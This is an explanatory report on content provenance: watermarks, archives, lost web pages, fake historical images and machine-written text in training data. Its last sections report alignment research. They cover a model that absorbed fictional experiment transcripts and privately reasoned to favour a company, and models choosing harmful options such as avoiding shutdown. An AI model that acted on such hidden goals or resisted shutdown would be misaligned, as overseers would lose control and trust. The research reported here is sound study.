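SynthID had marked just over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). By May 2026, Google counted more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The rise from 100 billion to the 180 billion in the gen-ai.news title implies more than half a billion new marked items a day.

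Google says people make about a million verification requests a day, and there are more than 500 new marked items for each request. At a million checks a day, checking each of the existing 180 billion marked items once would take almost 500 years.

One detector covers the output of several large companies that use Google's SynthID watermark, which helps historians. Google has a strong reason to maintain the detector because it has so many partners and so much marked content. A small company's watermark is more likely to be forgotten. But if Google ever drops SynthID, all its partners' marks could become unreadable at once.

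The public page also limits what a historian can do. For an image, it reports only whether it detected a watermark, although for video and audio it marks the segments that contain one. According to Rijo, it accepts 20 file formats. If her copy is in any other format, she must convert it first, which re-encodes it once more. The terms of use prohibit automated bulk checks, so she couldn't scan a million files to estimate the share of AI pictures on a closed network, as she did in the section on image watermarks.

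### Depositing detectors before they are needed

The closure clause is a kind of escrow, an arrangement in which an outside party holds something until an agreed event occurs. It would work better if companies made the deposit while they were still healthy, and two older systems show that this is practical.

Internet domain registries regularly deposit their data with independent agents, under contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. If a registry fails, an emergency operator can take over its most important services. Under EU law, a company that issues certificates for qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones, must maintain a termination plan that its supervisor checks. It must also arrange for its records to stay accessible for an appropriate period after it closes. The watermark rules have no equivalent, though the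 problem is much the same.

A useful deposit would contain the detector, all its keys with their dates, the thresholds and the supporting software. It should also include a few thousand marked and unmarked files with the scores they ought to produce. Every few years, the archive could run the detector on these files and compare the scores. Without this test, a failure might go unnoticed until 2056, when the people who understood the system might no longer be alive.

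Companies will worry about theft, since a leaked detector would help people remove or forge marks on new content. A company could wait to deposit its detector until it stops using the watermark for new output. This protects current marks, but the detector could be lost if the company closes first. Alternatively, the company could encrypt the deposit and use secret sharing to split the key among several institutions. For example, any three of five institutions could rebuild the key together, but two would learn nothing about it from their parts.

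Splitting the key also guards against the loss of an institution. If each of five institutions has an 86% chance of still having its part after 30 years, which corresponds to a loss rate of 0.5% a year, the chance that at least three do is about 98%. At the 3% annual loss rate in the example above, it would be only about 32%, which is worse than trusting one equally fragile holder, so national libraries would be much better partners than start-ups. The encrypted files also need to be stored in several places, because the key is useless without them.

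#### Saving the answer instead of the detector

An archive could also run the detectors now and keep the results. The Code makes this easier because signatories will, on request, provide a detection result in a signed file that contains at least a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. If an archive stores that file with the picture, a reader in 2056 can see the detector's 2026 result without needing the detector.

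The signature on the result will age like any other, so the archive would have to renew it with fresh time-stamps. The hash also ties the result to the archive's copy, so it would not match the historian's copy if a network had recompressed hers. She could still compare the two pictures by eye. A negative result is also worth saving, though it only covers the marks the detector was designed to detect.

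The archive would have to ask for the results and store them itself, because the Code's privacy rules require companies to delete submitted content right after checking it. The remaining obstacle is volume, since limits like Google's would make it impossible to check a collection of ten million pictures by hand. But the Code requires signatories to give independent researchers, research institutions, the media and several other groups free access with no cap on the number of requests. It does not name libraries or archives among these groups, so an archive might first have to show that it counts as a research institution.

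## What lost provenance does to archives and historical records

Suppose that in 2031 the historian's social network announces it will close in three months. Some users export their own posts, while volunteers and web archives copy as many public pages as they can. Most of them get the versions the network shows viewers, which it compressed and probably stripped of credentials years earlier. The company may still have the uploaded originals, but nothing obliges it to give them to an archive. An archive could therefore preserve the flood picture perfectly from 2031 onwards and know almost nothing about its earlier history.

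Platforms sometimes lose files without warning. In 2019 Myspace admitted that, while moving its servers, it had lost music uploaded between 2003 and 2015. The press reported that about 50 million songs were lost. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, later published 490,000 of them, about 1%, because academic researchers happened to have collected copies for a study.

### How much disappears

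For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center took almost a million pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots, and checked in October 2023 whether they still existed. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone. Across all the years from 2013 to 2023, 25% were gone, and most of those had vanished from websites that were otherwise still working.

Posts on social media can disappear much faster. Pew also followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023, and within about three months 18% were no longer public. Half of those disappeared within six days of being posted, so an archive that starts copying only when a network announces its closure will miss them.

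These figures are conservative, because Pew counted a page as lost only if the server returned a definite error. A page can also stay online while its content changes. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites 2016 research in which more than 75% of the web references in scholarly papers led to content that had changed since the author cited it.

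Web archives recover part of what is lost. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up Pew's pages and several other samples in the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of old web pages.

| Sample | Dead on the live web | Dead, but in the Wayback Machine | Lost from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5.4 million of Pew's addresses, 2013–2023 | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| Pew's 1 million general web pages, 2013–2023 | 27% | 13% | 14% |
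| 88,000 links from New York Times articles of 2013 | 40% | 38% | 2% |
| 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's own index, 1996–2021 | 65% | 65% | 0% |

The last two rows overstate how much the Archive preserves. The researchers found the newspaper articles in the Wayback Machine, which makes the linked pages more likely to be there too, and the final sample contains only pages that the Archive had already saved. Pew's recent pages also look safer than they are, because the Archive has taken in Common Crawl's newer data. The pages from 2013 are a better guide. The Archive had saved about 38% of those that had disappeared from the live web, which leaves almost a quarter of that year's pages missing from both the live web and the Archive.

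### News sites that block web archives

Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) describes a new cause of loss. By January 2026, major publishers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, had begun to block the Internet Archive because they feared that AI companies would take articles from its collections as training data. By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that European media are doing the same.

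The New York Times complained in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies "unfettered access" to its articles. The Internet Archive replies that it limits, filters and monitors automated use. No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles this way. The publishers' worry is still understandable, since they are trying to sell the same material to AI companies or are suing over it.

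As Fortune (2026) points out, an outside archive can show that an outlet changed a story after publication, which the outlet's own archive can't do. Few places hold such outside copies. The Wayback Machine holds more than all other web archives combined, according to *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all* (2025), a post on WS-DL, a blog by web-archiving researchers. The same researchers studied four Arabic and English news outlets and found that 65% of stories from 1999 to 2013 had never been archived, compared with 21% of stories from 2013 to 2022. The blocks could undo much of that improvement.

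### How archivists vouch for a file without a mark

Archives dealt with unsigned material long before computers. Their main principle is that a record's authenticity comes from its documented custody and its relationship to other records. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026), a white paper from a group led by the Library of Congress, traces this principle to the nineteenth century. A letter that has always been in a ministry's files, between the letter it answers and the reply it received, is much harder to fake than a loose sheet from an attic.

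For a digital photograph, an archive would typically do the following:

1. It records who delivered the file, when, and what that person said about its origin.
2. It computes a hash of the file, which archivists usually call a checksum, and stores it separately.
3. It keeps copies in several places, ideally under different managers. It recomputes the checksums regularly and replaces any copy that no longer matches.
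4. It logs everything it does to the file. Many archives use a standard called PREMIS, which has fields for the event, the date, the software, the person responsible and the result.

Checksums are good at catching silent changes. In *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024), researchers tried to re-download the source files for five years of releases of Guix, a free software collection that records a checksum for each file. In the oldest release, 1% of the files were still online at their original address but no longer matched their checksums. Without the checksums, anyone downloading those files would have had no reason to suspect a change.

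However, a checksum can reveal only changes made after the archive computes it. If someone swapped the flood picture for a fake in 2030, an archive that received the file in 2031 would compute the checksum from the fake and preserve it. A dishonest employee could also replace both a file and its checksum. Copies under independent management make this harder, because the employee would have to alter the records of several institutions.

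When a web archive collects a page over a secure connection, its software can verify that it is connected to the right server, but it can't prove this to anyone else. Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification*, a specification for signed web archives, concludes that current web standards provide no way to prove that a server delivered a certain page at a certain time. The archive can sign what it collected, but readers then have to decide whether they trust the archive.

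The greatest weakness of all these records is that they stay in the archive. Murray and Sternfeld write that such provenance "does not travel well". When someone downloads the flood picture and posts it elsewhere, the custody log does not go with it, and the people who see the new post are often the ones who most need the log.

### When the archive changes the file format

Archives sometimes convert files because software for the old format is disappearing. Suppose in 2040 an archive converts the press photographer's signed JPEG to a newer format. The conversion changes the bytes, so the manifest's hard binding no longer matches, and the verifier returns the same error it would return if someone had tampered with the photo.

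The safest solution is to keep the original bytes as well as the new copy. Software can check the old hash if it can find the manifest and read the bytes, even if it can't display a JPEG. The archive would still have to renew the time-stamps, and it would need more storage, but a reader in 2056 could check the photographer's own signature.

Alternatively, the archive can sign the new copy, with a manifest that names the old file as its source. Readers would then have to take the archive's word that the new picture came from the old one, unless the archive has kept the original so that an expert can compare the two. Archives would therefore do best to keep the original and sign the new copy.

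If an archive converts an image losslessly, preserving every pixel value, it can also check the result by hashing the decoded pixels before and after. The two hashes should be identical even though the files differ. This check doesn't work with lossy formats, which include nearly everything saved from social networks.

Project ARCHANGEL, which ran from 2017 to 2019, tried to solve this problem for video. The UK's National Archives, the University of Surrey and their partners computed signatures from each video's content that stayed stable when the compression format changed, and stored them on a blockchain that several archives would maintain jointly. Murray and Sternfeld report that the method could detect tampering, but the trial covered only 256 minutes of audiovisual material, and each partner needed staff and equipment to run its part of the network. A signature that stays stable under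 recompression may also miss a very small edit, as fingerprints do.

### What libraries and archives have done with C2PA

The Library of Congress started a working group on C2PA for government, libraries, archives and museums in January 2025. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists the questions the group collected, including how to link a derivative to its original, how to certify a copy made for a researcher and how to authenticate a redacted record. A reader cautioned the group not to promise more than C2PA can deliver. The Library replied that C2PA was one option among several.

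FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft guidance published in August by a group of US federal agencies, advises archives to decide in advance what happens to a file's bindings when they convert it, and what to do when a signature has expired or can't be checked. It also advises them to distinguish between information they have verified, information that an identified source has asserted, and information that nobody can independently verify. An archive that doesn't need outside signatures may simply extend its PREMIS records, and the draft includes a table that translates between PREMIS and C2PA.

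That flexibility is sensible because a signature from 2026 needs constant upkeep to remain useful in 2056, whereas a custody log just has to be preserved. But people will believe the log only if they trust the archive, and C2PA is better suited to copies that leave the archive. Murray and Sternfeld suggest using it for those copies, for example to state that a file is an access copy released by a particular repository.

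Archives still have little practical experience with Content Credentials. *2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) describes the preparations at Northwestern University's libraries. Staff had chosen the fields that users would see, such as the title, the date and a permanent identifier leading back to the catalogue, but had not yet tested signing. The library's repository software didn't record what it did to files. The university could get free certificates meant for email, but nobody on campus had ever generated one. These certificates probably lack the purpose code that C2PA's official trust list now requires. If so, verifiers would grade the signatures Valid but not Trusted.

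Web archives are at an even earlier stage. They store pages in the WARC format, which preserves each file as the server sent it, so a picture that arrives with an intact manifest keeps it. But according to *c2pa-warc*, a software package by an independent developer, the C2PA specification has no method for attaching a manifest to the WARC file itself.

Starling Lab, run by Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, wants to protect material starting at the moment of capture. It combines C2PA records with storage on a decentralised network. One of its aims is to preserve the Foundation's 56,000 testimonies from Holocaust survivors. Invented pictures already threaten this part of the historical record.

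### Invented pictures of real events

In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial protested about Facebook pages that posted AI-generated portraits of supposed victims. Some posts showed people who had never existed, while others attached invented faces to the stories of real victims. BBC journalists traced many of these posts to a network of content creators, some of them in Pakistan, who were trying to earn the money Facebook pays for popular posts.

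In January 2026, German memorial institutions, including those at former concentration camps, published an open letter asking social networks to act against such images without waiting for complaints and to stop paying the people who post them. The institutions warned that the pictures trivialise the Holocaust and make people doubt authentic documents.

Fake images do archives the most harm by making real ones harder to find. Prisoners at Auschwitz secretly took only four known photographs of the killing there, in 1944. A content farm can make thousands of fake camp pictures in a day. The originals remain safe in the museum, and experts are unlikely to be fooled, but someone searching social media may see many fakes before reaching a real photograph.

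In September 2023, a Google Images search for "tank man", the protester who blocked a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, returned an AI-generated selfie above the real pictures of him. The famous photographs show him from a distance, so a reader who knew nothing about the event could easily have taken the selfie for a better photograph of it.

Restoration can also falsify a picture, with or without AI. In 2021 the magazine Vice published coloured versions of portraits that the Khmer Rouge had taken of prisoners at Tuol Sleng, a Cambodian prison where almost all of them were later killed. The artist had given some of them smiles. Cambodia's culture ministry protested, and Vice withdrew the article. People could prove the alteration because the museum at the prison still had the original portraits.

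People can easily make such changes by accident with AI tools. If a face is only 20 pixels wide, a program that enlarges it has to invent most of the detail. The result looks sharper than the original, so people may share it instead, and search engines may then rank it higher. It isn't clear how often this happens. FADGI's draft would at least help archives label the results. For example, it calls a picture "AI-assisted" if software corrected the colours and "AI-modified" if software replaced a damaged part with new content. An enlarged face belongs in the second group, even if the person who enlarged it only wanted a clearer picture.

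### Real records dismissed as fake

The opposite problem is that a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real recording as fake as people learn that anyone can fake one. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing scandals as misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal from a written report or a video, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. After a written report, the denial increased support for the politician and worked better than staying silent or apologising. After a video, the researchers found no clear benefit.

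The video result offers little reassurance. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before most people could make a realistic video by typing a sentence of instructions. Viewers who have since seen hundreds of convincing fakes may be more willing to believe a denial. The experiments also measured how people reacted to a politician's statement soon after they had read or seen the evidence, whereas a historian would have decades to look for other sources.

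An earlier experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick shows how a fake can make people doubt other content too. About 2,000 people in the UK watched versions of a deepfake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than deceived, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at a Michigan airport was an AI fake. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists quickly found other photographs and videos that confirmed the picture. A similar claim made in 2056 about a smaller event from 2026 would be harder to disprove, because many of the witnesses will have died and most of the other recordings may have vanished.

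Lost provenance helps people who falsely claim that a genuine record is fake, because a missing credential can itself make a file seem less trustworthy, as the World Privacy Forum notes. Forensic detectors may not settle the dispute. In one benchmark cited by Jia and colleagues, the detector DRCT scored 90% overall but 64% on redigitised pictures, such as photographs of a screen. Archives often receive old pictures that have been redigitised.

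### Is this a break in the historical record?

Many archivists and historians would say that losing provenance signals doesn't create a new kind of problem for archives. Murray and Sternfeld call current debates "not unprecedented" and see them as an extension of problems that archives have always had. Nearly all historical sources are unsigned, and many are forged. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, which supposedly gave the pope power over the western Roman Empire, was a forgery, partly by pointing out that its Latin contained words from a later period. He didn't need a mark on the document to do this. Historians ask who made a source, why, how it reached them and whether independent sources agree, and they can ask the same questions about a picture from 2026. They would have to ask these questions even if the picture were signed, since somebody could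 sign a staged photograph.

Joshua Sternfeld is somewhat more pessimistic when writing alone. In Encoding the Past's *Preserving Trust in AI Knowledge Ecosystems*, he calls AI's disruption of the system that turns records into trusted knowledge "distinctive", and warns that an erosion of trust would deprive society of a critical connection to its past. The two positions are partly compatible, since the joint paper also describes the scale, speed and visibility of the changes as new. They differ on whether a large enough change in scale can defeat methods that worked before.

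Lost provenance probably can make some kinds of evidence harder to trust. Historians have often trusted ordinary material because nobody had a reason to forge it. In 1950 a forger might have spent weeks on a politician's letter, but not on forty snapshots of a minor flood. The false Holocaust portraits show that this reasoning no longer holds. Their makers didn't need to care about the subject, because the pictures cost almost nothing to make and any popular topic could earn money.

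Cheap forgery also weakens corroboration, which works only if the sources are independent. Suppose the historian has five pictures of the flooded square from five accounts, and each has a 10% chance of being fake. If the fakes are independent of one another, the chance that all five are fake is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. But if there is a 2% chance that one person generated the whole set, the chance that all five are fake is at least 2%, which is 2,000 times higher. Making five consistent pictures from different angles used to take a film crew. Custody records would help her here, because they could show that the five pictures came from different people at different times.

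In 1983 the German magazine Stern bought dozens of volumes of Hitler's supposed diaries from the forger Konrad Kujau. Handwriting experts had declared samples genuine, but some of the documents they used for comparison were also Kujau's forgeries. Chemical tests soon exposed the diaries, because the paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers began using only after the war. A digital file has no paper to test, and a historian in 2056 who compares a doubtful picture with others from the same web collection may accept a fake because the others are fake too.

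Even a historian who is very good at spotting fakes will miss many if there are enough of them. If she catches 95% of fakes and never rejects a real photograph, she will miss five in a collection of 1,000 real photographs and 100 fakes. If the same collection had 100,000 fakes, she would miss 5,000, or five for every real photograph.

Traditional methods still work well where custody is good. A print that a museum catalogued in 1995 can't have come from an image generator, and a web page that an archive captured in 2015 is nearly as safe from that doubt, as long as the archive's records are sound. Large events also leave many kinds of evidence, so a historian can confirm a flood from river gauges, insurance claims and town files even if she doubts every picture of it.

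But she can't use those sources to check whether a particular picture is real. The river gauge shows how high the water rose, but not whether the woman in the photograph was standing in it. That kind of detail usually comes from private individuals, whose posts are the most likely to reach an archive as compressed copies from a deleted account, with no record of who took the pictures.

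## What lost provenance does to the text that future models are trained on

AI developers copy many of the same web pages as archives do. The historian wants to know whether one account of the flood is genuine, but a developer trains on billions of pages and can tolerate being wrong about any one of them, as long as the mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction.

### From a web page to a training corpus

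Suppose that a local news site publishes an article about the flood in October 2026. Claude wrote most of it, so the words carry Anthropic's watermark. A line under the headline reads "Written with AI", a tag in the page's code repeats this, and the photograph has a content credential. Developers keep many details of their methods secret, but the article would typically go through these steps:

1. **Crawling.** Software downloads the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, whose non-profit foundation has published web snapshots since 2008. The snapshot keeps the page's code as the server sent it, so the label, the tag and the watermark all survive. The credential is in the picture file, which a text corpus leaves out.
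2. **Text extraction.** A program separates the article from menus, adverts and code. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, did this with a tool called trafilatura, and 58% of Common Crawl's captures yielded the 500 characters they required. The tag goes with the code. The line under the headline survives only if the program counts it as part of the article.
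3. **Deduplication.** Software removes repeated pages. If ten other sites copied the article without its label, and the software keeps one of the eleven copies at random, the labelled copy has a 9% chance of being the one. All eleven contain the watermark.
4. **Quality filtering.** Rules or a small classifier throw out spam and garbled prose. Fluent machine-written text probably passes easily.
5. **Rephrasing.** Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner form. As with any thorough paraphrase, this removes most of the watermark.
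6. **Splitting into tokens.** The words become numbers, and software joins the documents and cuts them into pieces of equal length. It can turn the numbers back into words, so a watermark that got this far is still readable. A note of where each document came from survives only if the developer stores it separately.

After the second step, the watermark is usually the only provenance signal left in the text, but no major developer appears to have said publicly that it filters training data by watermark.

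A company could do this for its own mark, because a text-watermark detector can check billions of pages with little compute. False alarms matter less here than they do to a historian. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text, so a 1% false-alarm rate would remove about 16 million unmarked pages, a small loss for the developer.

A company will find its rivals' marks harder to detect than its own, because detection requires the rivals' keys and most companies don't offer a public text detector. Even a filter with every company's keys would miss most of the machine-written text on the web in 2026, because that text dates from before Anthropic and OpenAI began to watermark text.

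### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay and colleagues produced the most careful estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 and ran them through forensic detectors, which guess from style whether text is AI-generated. To correct for the detectors' errors, they measured the false alarm rate on pages from before 2022, when almost any flagged page had to be a false alarm, and the miss rate on collections of known AI text.

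The correction works much like the one for counting watermarked pictures. On English pages, the main detector raised false alarms on 4.5% of the old pages and caught about 72.5% of known AI text. If it flagged 27% of English pages today, the true share would be

(0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) ≈ 0.33.

The researchers' full model also allows for a page's language, length, type of address and position in the web's network of links.

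| Pages | Share containing AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | 24% |
| English only | 33% |
| No English | 17% |
| .com addresses | 30% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | 6% |
| The most widely linked sites | 12% |
| The least linked sites | 28% |

The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before that. The model's estimate of the overall share is between 22.9% and 24.4%, but that range is probably too narrow. The main detector caught only 36% of known AI text in languages other than English, and the samples for that test came from models of about 2023. The team had no test data for the languages of more than half of the non-English pages.

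*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew study, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages from July 2026. It used the same main detector but reported the results without correction. Pew's set-up flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, which suggests a stricter threshold that would also miss more AI text. The two studies would agree if Pew's set-up caught about 28% of AI-written pages. That seems low but not impossible, so a cautious reader might put the AI-written share of English pages between a tenth and a third.

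Signs of AI are much more common on recent pages. Pew Research Center found them on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew could date only the 10% to 15% of pages that have a publication date in their code, and these may not be typical. But Dolezal and colleagues, using pages from the Internet Archive, reached a similar figure of 35% for newly published websites.

None of these figures measures the share of machine-written text in an actual training set, which depends on how the developer filters its data and how much the developer adds from books, code and licensed sources. A developer that favours widely linked sites will take in less machine-written text.

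### What happens when models learn from models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about training models on other models' output in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, the models lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

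#### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest example is a model that consists of one bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean and a variance (a measure of how widely the values spread). In each round, a computer draws M values from the current curve, computes their mean and variance, and uses these for the next curve. The variance changes as follows:

new variance = old variance × χ² / (M − 1),

where χ² is a random number that averages M − 1. The multiplier therefore averages exactly 1, and the variance might be expected to stay near its starting value. It shrinks because the changes multiply. A round with a multiplier of 0.5 and a round with 1.5 average out to 1, but together they leave only 0.75 of the variance. After n rounds, the typical variance is roughly

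original variance × e^(−n/M).

With 100 values per round, about 90% of the variance remains after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size, the variance eventually falls to zero.

Sample size matters a great deal. With a million values per round, 500 rounds would typically reduce the variance by only 0.05%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) confirms that the number of rounds before a Gaussian collapses is roughly the number of samples. Since training sets contain trillions of words, this result alone is no reason to worry about common material.

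Rare material is more vulnerable. Suresh and colleagues also show that the time a model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original corpus. The same reasoning applies to facts. Suppose that each model reproduces every fact at exactly the frequency it saw, and that each new corpus is the same size as the last and comes entirely from the latest model. The chance that a fact has vanished is then:

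| Times in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

A survivor's account of the flood that appears on three web pages would probably be lost after ten generations, while the flood's date, which appears on thousands, would survive. Real models are likely to do worse with rare facts than this ideal model, because generated text tends to leave them out, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains.

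Shumailov's team also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Performance fell when they kept none of the original text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first generation trained on machine text placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. Keeping some of the original text therefore looks like the remedy, though this result got much less attention than the warning.

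#### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that experiments like this throw away the old data in every round. The web doesn't work that way, since new text joins the old. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

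c × n

when new data replace the old, and

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

when data accumulate. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and about 1.63 times in the second. By the nth generation, the newest data make up only 1/n of the total, so their noise has less and less influence, and the effect on squared error shrinks with 1/n².

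The team found the same pattern in small language models that wrote children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, the models got worse and started inventing words. When the stories accumulated, performance stayed level or improved. In a model that generated faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Keeping the old data therefore prevents runaway failure, but some variety may still be lost.

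The live web falls between the two cases. Old pages keep vanishing from it, so a developer that trained only on each year's web would unintentionally replace part of its data. The developer can avoid this by saving old crawls, which doesn't require knowing which pages a machine wrote.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better as its training set grows. That doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving with more data without getting worse from one generation to the next. Much of the dispute comes from people using "model collapse" to mean different things. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict.

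#### Synthetic text on purpose

Developers also deliberately train on machine-written text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how small models now rephrase web pages as questions and answers or instructional passages. It also reports that research organisations have put substantial computing power into building ever larger collections of such text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic training recipe.

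*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested the idea by training more than 1,000 language models. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. Mixtures that included textbooks written entirely by a model showed patterns like those that collapse theory predicts.

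The rephrased text probably helps because its facts still come from a source page and the model only improves the presentation. A textbook that a model writes without a source can contain only what the model has already learned. A detector that labels text "machine-written" can't distinguish the two, so a developer that threw out everything with that label would lose useful data. The developer doesn't need a detector for text it generated itself, since its own records are more reliable than any watermark.

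### Harms other than collapse

#### Errors that come back as sources

Suppose a flood killed 14 people, but a chatbot gives the death toll as 41. A content site publishes the wrong figure, and other sites use AI tools to rewrite its article. The next model might then train on 60 pages with the wrong figure and 20 with the right one. Deduplication catches exact copies but often misses rewritten ones, so a single mistake looks like 60 independent sources.

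Watermarks would help only a little, because a machine may have written some of the correct pages too. The developer would need to know that the 60 pages came from one answer, and few signals record that. A credential can list the files someone used to make a picture, but plain web text almost never comes with such a record.

It isn't clear how common this is. In an abstract reprinted in Library Journal infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), Dolezal and colleagues report no statistically significant evidence that the increase in AI text has reduced the web's factual accuracy or stylistic diversity. Their data end in mid-2025, and an average over the whole web could hide serious errors on obscure subjects.

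#### Test answers and canary strings

Developers measure models with standard tests, which lose their value if the answers get into the training data. To prevent this, BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, included a canary string in every test file. The string was a unique sequence of characters, and developers were meant to search for it and discard any document that contained it. Other test-makers adopted the idea.

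A canary string is the simplest kind of provenance signal, and it is easily lost when text is copied. Someone who posts a test question on a forum has no reason to include the string, which is a long random code. Text extraction may discard the string if it is in a page's footer, and a paraphrase will leave it out.

The odds are also worse than for an archive, because a canary string has to survive on every copy, while a historian needs only one copy of a photograph with its credential intact. If a test question has 20 copies on the web, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the string, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 keep it. In the other 88% of cases, at least one unmarked copy can get past the filter.

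Anthropic described its filters in a report on Claude Opus 4.5. Besides searching for canary strings, it looked for exact matches with test questions and discarded documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. The last method can still catch a copy with small changes, but changing every twentieth token leaves no matching sequence.

Rephrased questions and model-written answers from AIME, a mathematics competition, got through all of these filters. In one example, Claude made a mistake and got the fraction 27,903/32,768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 60,671, but Claude wrote 237, the correct answer to the original problem, which it had evidently memorised.

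According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, both Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, so documents that contained it must have been in their training data. Google searches for the text of the tests instead of filtering by canary string. A commenter who knows Gemini's training argues that this is stronger because it catches a question whether or not the string is still attached. That is true for known questions, but the search misses related material, such as a transcript of a model discussing a test. The post recommends using both methods. Filtering by canary string takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out.

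#### Transcripts that lost their context

Anthropic researchers ran experiments in which a model read a fictional story about its own training that featured a chicken company called Jones Foods. They published about 150,000 transcripts, which ended up in Claude Opus 4's training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 then sometimes behaved as if the story were true. When asked how it was, for example, it reasoned privately that it should put the interests of Jones Foods first.

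Anthropic largely removed the behaviour with further training and found no sign of wider effects on the model. But it can no longer rely on tests related to that research for this model, and it now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. The strings will help if people copy whole files, but a journalist who quotes one exchange will probably leave out both the string and the explanation that the story was fictional.

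Of the harms in this section, this one is closest to the historian's problem. The words were intact, but the information that the scenario was an experiment was missing. This was a bigger problem than the fact that a machine had written them.

#### Stories about misbehaving AI

Text about AI can affect a model trained on it even when the text's context is clear. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in situations where a harmful choice, such as avoiding shutdown, would be useful to the assistant.

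| Training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| With about 1% extra text on misbehaving AI | 51% |
| With about 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% |

The model with the increase to 51% did no worse than the ordinary one on a second set of questions. The improvement did carry over to those questions, and much of it remained after later safety training.

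Provenance plays almost no part in this. The researchers removed text by subject, using a list of blocked terms, so a novel about an evil computer is treated the same way whoever wrote it. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, and the added examples were machine-written.

### The trace a watermark leaves in a model

A watermark can also show that a developer trained on another company's output. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a model with a green-list watermark to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then mixed some of them into the data used to fine-tune a second model. The second model picked up a faint version of the watermark's preference for green words, an effect they call radioactivity.

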